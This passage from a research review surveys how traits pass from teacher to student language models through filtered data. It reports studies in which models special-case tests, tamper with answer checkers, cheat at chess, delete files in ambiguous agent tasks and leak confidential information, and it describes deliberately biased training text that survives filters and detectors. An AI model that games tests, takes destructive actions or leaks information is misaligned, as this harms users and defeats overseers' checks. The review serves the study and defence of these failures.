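In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues asked a teacher for faithful paraphrases, which restrict the meaning of its text rather than the form, as number sequences do. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt expressing love for an animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, along with any that contained words related to the animal. They compared students of this teacher with students of a neutral teacher that had paraphrased the same sentences.

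In a harder follow-up test, the teacher that loved dolphins had to paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as calling them "vicious bullies", and the eagle teacher did the same for eagles. The table shows how many percentage points more often each student named the animal its teacher loved than the neutral teacher's student did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
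| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

The insults hardly affected the increase in how often the student named dolphins. Simply reading about dolphins cannot explain that increase, because the neutral teacher's student named them about as often after training on the insults (34.4%) as before (31.8%). A further check found softened insults in only 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones. The unrelated sentences, which did not mention dolphins, produced a similar increase.

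The smaller effects are less certain. The wolf result has a p-value of 0.026, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five animals. The significance tests also account for variation between questions but not between training runs or batches of teacher text, and Nief and colleagues found that results with number sequences depend heavily on the batch. No human checked the full set of paraphrases for subtle differences in tone. The students were trained through OpenAI's service, so the training method behind these results is undisclosed too.

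An ordinary correctness filter would not remove any of these paraphrases, since all of them are accurate. Researchers have used less restricted data to test two separate questions: whether a search over the whole collection could detect the preference, and whether the preference can reach a different model through natural text.

### From a favourite animal to a shortcut

A preference for one animal is simpler than a shortcut, which applies only when its cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested a conditional rule by training Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number sequences that contained no names or French.

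The students answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on the other prompts. The students' rate was 20.2% on prompts with female names that the teachers had not seen in training. So a conditional rule can pass through numbers, though weakly. The researchers helped the transfer by keeping only the half of the sequences most typical of the teacher and by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A student trained only on the written numbers, from a different teacher with the same rule, needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. Its rate reached 17.0% during training but was 8.5% at the end.

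Skills show a similar pattern. A student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on ordinary text about other subjects, written by the letter-counting teacher from the same model family. Since the student could already count letters a little before this training, the text may mostly have strengthened an existing ability. To test a new skill, the researchers taught a teacher to compute the outputs of a small random network with four inputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained on the words alone explained none of it, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

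These results also weaken the steering-vector account. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector directly on the random network's task, and it did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. When they shifted all the inputs by a half, so that they fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. The student had evidently learned something that one vector at one layer does not capture.

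Students can also inherit something less specific than the teacher's attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that love a thing with teachers that hate it, and tested how their students represent images. Both kinds of teacher shifted the students' representations towards the thing to a similar degree. But the students' written answers differed. Students of teachers that hate crimson named it as their favourite only 3% of the time, against 65% for students of teachers that love it. A student might likewise become more sensitive to a cue without adopting the teacher's rule for using it.

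A preference for one animal is also easier to pass on because the number sequences the student trains on contain no evidence against it. In ordinary distillation, the student also sees task examples, which can support or contradict a shortcut far more directly than a faint pattern in unrelated text can.

The need for a common base model narrows the risk further. If the base model learned a shortcut in pretraining, both teacher and student already have it, so training on the teacher's numbers would add little. The numbers could still pass on a shortcut that the teacher acquired later. To test this, one of Zhang and Pavlick's most biased students, which got almost every HANS example wrong where word overlap misleads, could serve as a teacher. It and a copy trained on balanced data could each generate number sequences, and two fresh copies of the original model could each be trained on one of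 the sets. None of these studies tried this with word overlap or any other heuristic from language tasks. In the closest test so far, Dubiński and colleagues used a vector to steer a teacher toward cheating at chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces, and trained students on its probabilities for number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

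## Filtered code and text that still pass on the behaviour

Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, and one of its tests wrongly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can take a shortcut by checking for exactly those inputs and returning 20, which passes the test without solving the problem. Even if a developer removes every such solution from a teacher's data, a student trained on the rest may still cheat more often than it did before training.

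### Honest solutions from a model told to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests, one of which was wrong. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, which it did 28% of the time. They drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and used a language model to discard any remaining cheats. They also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. This left 146 examples, each with written reasoning and an honest solution.

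They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the cheating prompt still in place and another with the prompt removed. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, again with a wrong test. The first copy cheated less than before training, as one would expect after training on honest solutions, but the second cheated significantly more. Both had trained on the same 146 responses, so the difference must come from removing the prompt. As in the one-bit experiment, the teacher's context contained something that was missing from the student's prompt.

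The researchers also trained copies on solutions that all cheated. They note that the copy trained on honest solutions without the prompt cheated nearly as much as one trained on cheating solutions with the prompt. One reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading, since a copy that always sees the prompt in training can learn to cheat only when told to. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the main result, which compares two copies trained on honest solutions.

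Another reader suspected that some cheats had slipped through the filter. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two programs and nobody has to judge whether the solution is honest. As a further control, training a student on honest solutions that the teacher wrote without the cheating prompt would show how much of the change comes from the prompt the teacher saw and how much from training on 146 solutions at all.

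### Where the habit sits

The solutions were honest, but half of the rationales before them mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In the example with the three numbers, the teacher noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, then wrote the correct function. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on such text taught the student to think about passing the tests, and that this sometimes led it to cheat.

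A commenter suggested that the filter might explain the result instead. If it mostly removes problems that tend to elicit cheating, the remaining examples come from problems where cheating is unnatural, yet still show a model talking about the tests. Drawing ten solutions per problem weakens this explanation, because even a problem on which the teacher cheats 90% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of producing at least one honest solution.

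The effect might also be subliminal, as when a preference passes from teacher to student through number sequences. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Training without the prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often. Every model still cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect is not purely subliminal, though it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning could add to it.

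The mixed results make sense if training pulls a model's rates of cheating and of discussing the tests towards those in the data. The data contains no cheating solutions, but half of the rationales discuss the tests. A model that seldom cheats has little cheating to unlearn, so the extra attention to tests can have the larger effect. The honest solutions matter more for a model that often cheats.

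Training students on the code alone would be the most direct test of whether they learn the habit from the reasoning that accompanies it. Several readers proposed this, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. They predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, which suggests they expected something besides the visible reasoning to matter in GPT-4o-mini.

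Turner concludes more broadly that training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded answer. One commenter questioned this, arguing that training only makes the written text more likely and may do so through a different computation from the one that produced it. The experiment can't settle this because the suspicious thoughts are part of the text the student learned to write. It also covers only one kind of coding task, and Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

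### Reversing the prompts

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and other researchers developed later in 2025, builds on the idea that if removing a bad prompt can teach a bad habit, adding one might prevent it. As Africa and Holmes (2026) summarise it in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the teacher writes under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the student trains on the result under a prompt that permits it. The student therefore practises behaving well even when its prompt would let it cheat.

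Inoculation prompting is a related method for data that still contains the bad behaviour. During training, a prompt that asks for the behaviour precedes every bad example. The student learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt and shows it much less when the prompt is absent. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles could cheat by tampering with the code that checked their answers. With an inoculation prompt, they cheated almost every time during training but hardly ever once the prompt was removed. Africa and Holmes cite other work in which inoculation prompting gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning.

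Any user can bring the behaviour back by typing the prompt, so Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a new token. They taught the model to associate the token with the behaviour, then removed the token before deployment. One of their trials used solutions hard-coded to pass the tests, much like the cheats in the first experiment. The table shows how often three models hard-coded their solutions to new problems. "Asked" means a user typed the English prompt or something close to it. Both inoculation methods also mixed in clean examples.

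| Model | No inoculation, not asked | English prompt, not asked | English prompt, asked | New token, not asked | New token, asked | Before training, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96% | 5% | 76% | 4% | 30% | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87% | 6% | 81% | 6% | 10% | 40% |

Both methods almost eliminated hard-coding when nobody asked for it. With the new token, Qwen and OLMo also hard-coded no more often on request than before training. The Gemma result is weak evidence about the token because Gemma nearly always hard-coded when asked, even before training. The new token did not work for sycophancy or harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour from users without deleting it.

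### Agents that learn to delete from safe plans

The cheating teacher left traces in its reasoning that a reader could find. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for a case without such traces. They studied agents, models that use tools to do things such as open, archive or delete files.

The researchers trained their main teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results in a log. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. One plan that passed the filter was only to use a report-writing tool to record the results of a load test.

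The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder action. In the first test, it wrote a plan that nobody carried out. In the second, it could take up to eight steps, look things up freely, and see the results of its actions.

There were two control students. The first student's teacher had trained on random harmless tasks. The second student's teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks as the deletion teacher, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The second teacher is close to the ideal clean teacher because it learned the same format from the same tasks.

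| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, several steps | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the first test, even the random-task student became much more destructive. Dang and colleagues explain that all the teachers wrote terse, single-action plans, so their students learned to commit to an action at once, and some of those actions were destructive. When the agents could investigate first, the control students chose a destructive action about as rarely as the untrained model. The deletion teacher's student chose one 20 points more often than the reversible-action teacher's student, which is good evidence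 of inheritance.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the student's rate in the first test varied across three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The student inherited a default for unclear cases, but it mostly obeyed explicit rules. In nearly every test where the prompt forbade destructive actions, it took them on 0–3% of tasks.

### Is the filter itself the message?

One possible explanation is that the student learns from what the filter removed. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that the teacher's plan for task $x$ is destructive. If the filter catches every destructive plan and the tasks were equally common beforehand, the share of task $x$ in the remaining data is

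$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \frac{1-d(x)}{\sum_{x'}\left[1-d(x')\right]}$$

Suppose the teacher writes equal numbers of plans for old files and for reports, and tries to delete something in 90% of the file plans and 10% of the report plans. Filtering out the plans with deletions leaves nine report plans for every file plan. Each remaining plan is harmless, but the filter would have created a corpus-level signal, because the proportions now reflect what the teacher tends to delete. A reader who checked the plans one at a time would approve them all and miss the imbalance.

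Dang and colleagues found some support for this idea. The filter removed almost nothing from the control teachers' plans but a large share of the deletion teacher's, and the share varied between training runs:

| Training run | Plans kept, of 400 | Tasks still represented, of 60 | Student: destructive action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 22 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 245 | 52 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 127 | 38 | 37.8% |

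The fewer plans the filter left, the more destructive the student became. The same pattern appeared in 8 of 10 conditions across the whole study, which could still be due to chance (p = 0.109). A simpler explanation is that the filter removes more plans from a teacher with a stronger tendency to delete, and that teacher may also influence its student more through some other route.

Dang and colleagues conclude from tests on larger models that the effect does not require heavy filtering. When they used Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as both teacher and student, the filter kept most of the plans, yet the rate of destructive behaviour still rose from 3.8% to 33.1% in the smaller student and from 6.6% to 22.8% in the larger one.

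However, these figures come from the first test, and the researchers ran their control students only with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With that model, the random-task student's rate rose by 15 points without any deletion teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 16 points could therefore come mostly from the general effect of learning to write terse plans. The 14-billion-parameter model's rise of 29 points is harder to explain that way. A cleaner test would train a control student on the reversible-action teacher's plans, but only for the tasks that survived the deletion teacher's filter.

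The other explanations are no stronger. The deletion teacher's plans were much shorter than the original model's, at 9 to 14 words compared with about 65, but so were the control teachers' plans. The deletion teacher's filtered plans named slightly less risky tools than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. Another language model, asked to remove any plan that hinted at deletion, removed only one, and the average rate did not fall. In one training run, dropping that plan raised the student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which shows how unstable these results are.

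Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. This conditional rule is closer to a shortcut, but none of the students inherited it. The teacher had learned the rule unevenly, choosing a destructive action first in 18% to 64% of cases with the trigger, so a teacher that had learned it better might give a different result.

### From one model family to another

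Number sequences seldom pass a preference to a model from a different family. Ordinary text may do so more easily, because part of its signal can be in meanings and phrasings that any language model recognises. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the filtered plans of a Llama teacher, and its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This is weak evidence, because the random-task Llama student had a larger gain and one of the three Qwen students ended below the starting rate. In an earlier experiment with shell commands, a Qwen student's use of its Llama teacher's favourite command rose from 0% to 45%, but on only 20 tasks.

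Dixit (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. The teacher was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the student was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Gemini wrote about 1,000 records of an agent at work, each a series of tool calls and results without reasoning. Some included harmful steps, such as one in which an agent that was supposed to analyse students' quiz results also lowered the priority of another program on the same computer. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps to make a filtered version. Dixit also had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write records that were harmless from the start.

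The test was unrelated to the training tasks. It put the model in a fictional workplace scenario and measured how often the model leaked confidential information in 1,000 attempts.

| Training data for Llama | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
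| Gemini's records with the harmful steps | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread through the whole record, so cutting out individual actions could not remove it. The records contain no reasoning, so this result can't be due to thoughts about cheating, which may explain Azarbal and colleagues' result.

But about 11 of the 20 points by which leaking rose also appear with Gemini records that were harmless from the start. Only the remaining 9 points depend on whether Gemini had been asked for harmful behaviour. Even those may have another cause, because deleting steps leaves gaps in a record, and a student might learn from those gaps to skip checks or act abruptly. Deleting the same number of random steps from the harmless records would test this. The leaking rates also come from a single prompt, and in other tests for scheming,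 no version of the model misbehaved.

### Finding a bias in the whole collection

Earlier in 2026, Draganov and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately bias training text so that the bias survives filtering and passes between model families. None of the filters and detectors they tried was reliable, even with knowledge of what to look for. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports more success from examining all the text in a collection at once.

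They used Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of the $n$ requests in the suspect collection, they embedded the recorded answer $a_i$ and subtracted the average embedding of the answers that $k$ clean models gave to the same request. Averaging these differences gives a signature $s$ for the collection:

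$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\phi(a_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(b_{ij})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding and $b_{ij}$ is clean model $j$'s answer to request $i$. The last step is to find the words whose embeddings are closest in direction to the signature.

A made-up example with two numbers per embedding shows why the subtraction matters. Let the first number measure how much a text concerns food and the second how British it sounds. A teacher with a fondness for Britain answers three everyday requests:

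| Request | Suspect answer | Clean answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.05) | (0.00, 0.05) |
| Bus times | (0.10, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.05) | (−0.02, 0.07) |
| Picnic plan | (0.51, 0.09) | (0.49, 0.06) | (0.02, 0.03) |
| Average | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.05) | (0.00, 0.05) |

Let "recipe" have the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and "London" (0.2, 0.9). The average suspect answer has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with "recipe" and 0.41 with "London", so the collection seems to be about food. The average difference between the suspect and clean answers has a similarity of 0.11 with "recipe" and 0.98 with "London". The food cancels out because the clean answers are about food too, and only the British tone remains.

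Averaging many answers can also reveal a bias too small to detect in any one of them. If the bias shifts each embedding by 0.05 and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the shift cannot be detected from one answer. Over 10,000 independent answers, the standard error of the average falls to 0.005, a tenth of the shift.

Some words are close to almost every signature, so Jürß and Liò also tried subtracting each word's average similarity to a range of other collections.

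### How well it works

Jürß and Liò tested the method on collections from three teachers, each biased towards the UK, New York City, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. Filters had already removed explicit references to the topic. They counted a topic as detected if at least one of the 20 closest words was related to it. The best configuration used a list of 780 terms, such as countries, companies and religions, from the public database Wikidata.

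| Clean answers from | Correct topic found | Wrong topic flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbiased copy of the teacher | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| Two other models | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The second row is more realistic, because a developer who suspects a collection may not know which model wrote it. When the teacher is unknown, the signature mixes the bias with the teacher's ordinary style. Subtracting the average similarity to other collections raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.83 when the teacher was known, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.37 when it wasn't. These are the best results from several combinations of word lists and embeddings, so detection might be less accurate on a new collection.

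The closest words also differed between teachers. With a larger word list and a simpler embedding, the closest words for the UK bias were "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub" for Google's Gemma, "telly", "bloke" and "Mum" for GPT-4.1, and "Enjoy", "Celebrate" and "Welcome" for Qwen. A person could guess Britain from GPT-4.1's words, but hardly from Qwen's.

This method and the word-label share $p(l \mid w)$ both detect small skews by combining many examples. The share requires labels and can only count words still in the text, but this data has no labels and a filter has removed the most obvious words. The clean model's answers serve as the baseline, as the one-third share did in Gardner and colleagues' test. Some of the signal must lie in combinations of words, because when the teacher was known, Sentence-BERT scored 0.78 on the larger word list, compared with 0.50 for an embedding that averages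 the words.

The method detects a topic but not the attitude towards it, so a collection that argues against Catholicism could look like one that favours it. It often confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the UK. Each test collection had one bias, and every answer in it came from the biased teacher. A real dataset might contain several biases or only a small share of biased text. The method always returns 20 words, and Jürß and Liò did not test it on unbiased collections, so its false-alarm rate on clean data is unknown.

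A dataset's topic would rarely help identify a spurious heuristic. For example, an inference dataset whose teacher relies on word overlap might have no unusual topic. One could instead compute a separate signature for each label and compare them, but nobody has tested whether that would reveal a heuristic.

### Predicting the behaviour before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a student will do, which would also reveal the attitude that Jürß and Liò's method misses. In *From Data to Behavior*, they feed the training examples to the untrained student and average its internal activations at the end of each example. They then add this average, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, to the model's activations $h$ while it answers test questions:

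$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)$$

If the model now names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. The test took about 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for actual training. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgements of the data detected nothing.

| Target of the bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
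|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size of the change. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on normal data also reduced the New York rate, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general caused most of the drop. Compared with that control, the biased data raised the rate by 2.6 points. A method that uses only the biased data can't separate these two effects.

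Wang and colleagues also report the "best result" over a range of values for $\alpha$, but do not define "best". If it means the highest rate, the method could never predict a fall, because the range includes $\alpha = 0$, which leaves the model unchanged. If it means the rate closest to the true outcome, choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing that outcome in advance. A fair test would choose $\alpha$ using some datasets and predict the results of others.

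The method did worse at predicting unsafe behaviour. Of four training sets, the two with the highest predicted rates of unsafe answers (52% and 47%) led to the lowest actual rates after training (45% and 42%).

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) argues that no single test can work for every trait, because traits reach the student through different parts of the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, he compared the student's first training update with the direction in which training had moved the teacher's weights. The cosine between the two predicted how much the student would learn, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. This check requires the teacher's weights, so a developer who has only the teacher's text can't use it.

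Filtering also failed as a safeguard in language models. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student trained to predict, yet the probability the student gave that name still rose to 40% on average. The preference passed through words with similar entries in the model's output layer, and editing that layer removed the preference. Scanning the finished student for words with unusually high probability can detect such a preference.

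A tendency to agree with false statements was harder to detect. Madl excluded the words that express agreement or correction from the training loss, and the students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Most of this effect depended on the inner layers, so editing the output layer would not remove it. Like a shortcut, the tendency depends on the input, since the model has to respond differently to true and false statements. In two model families, none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.
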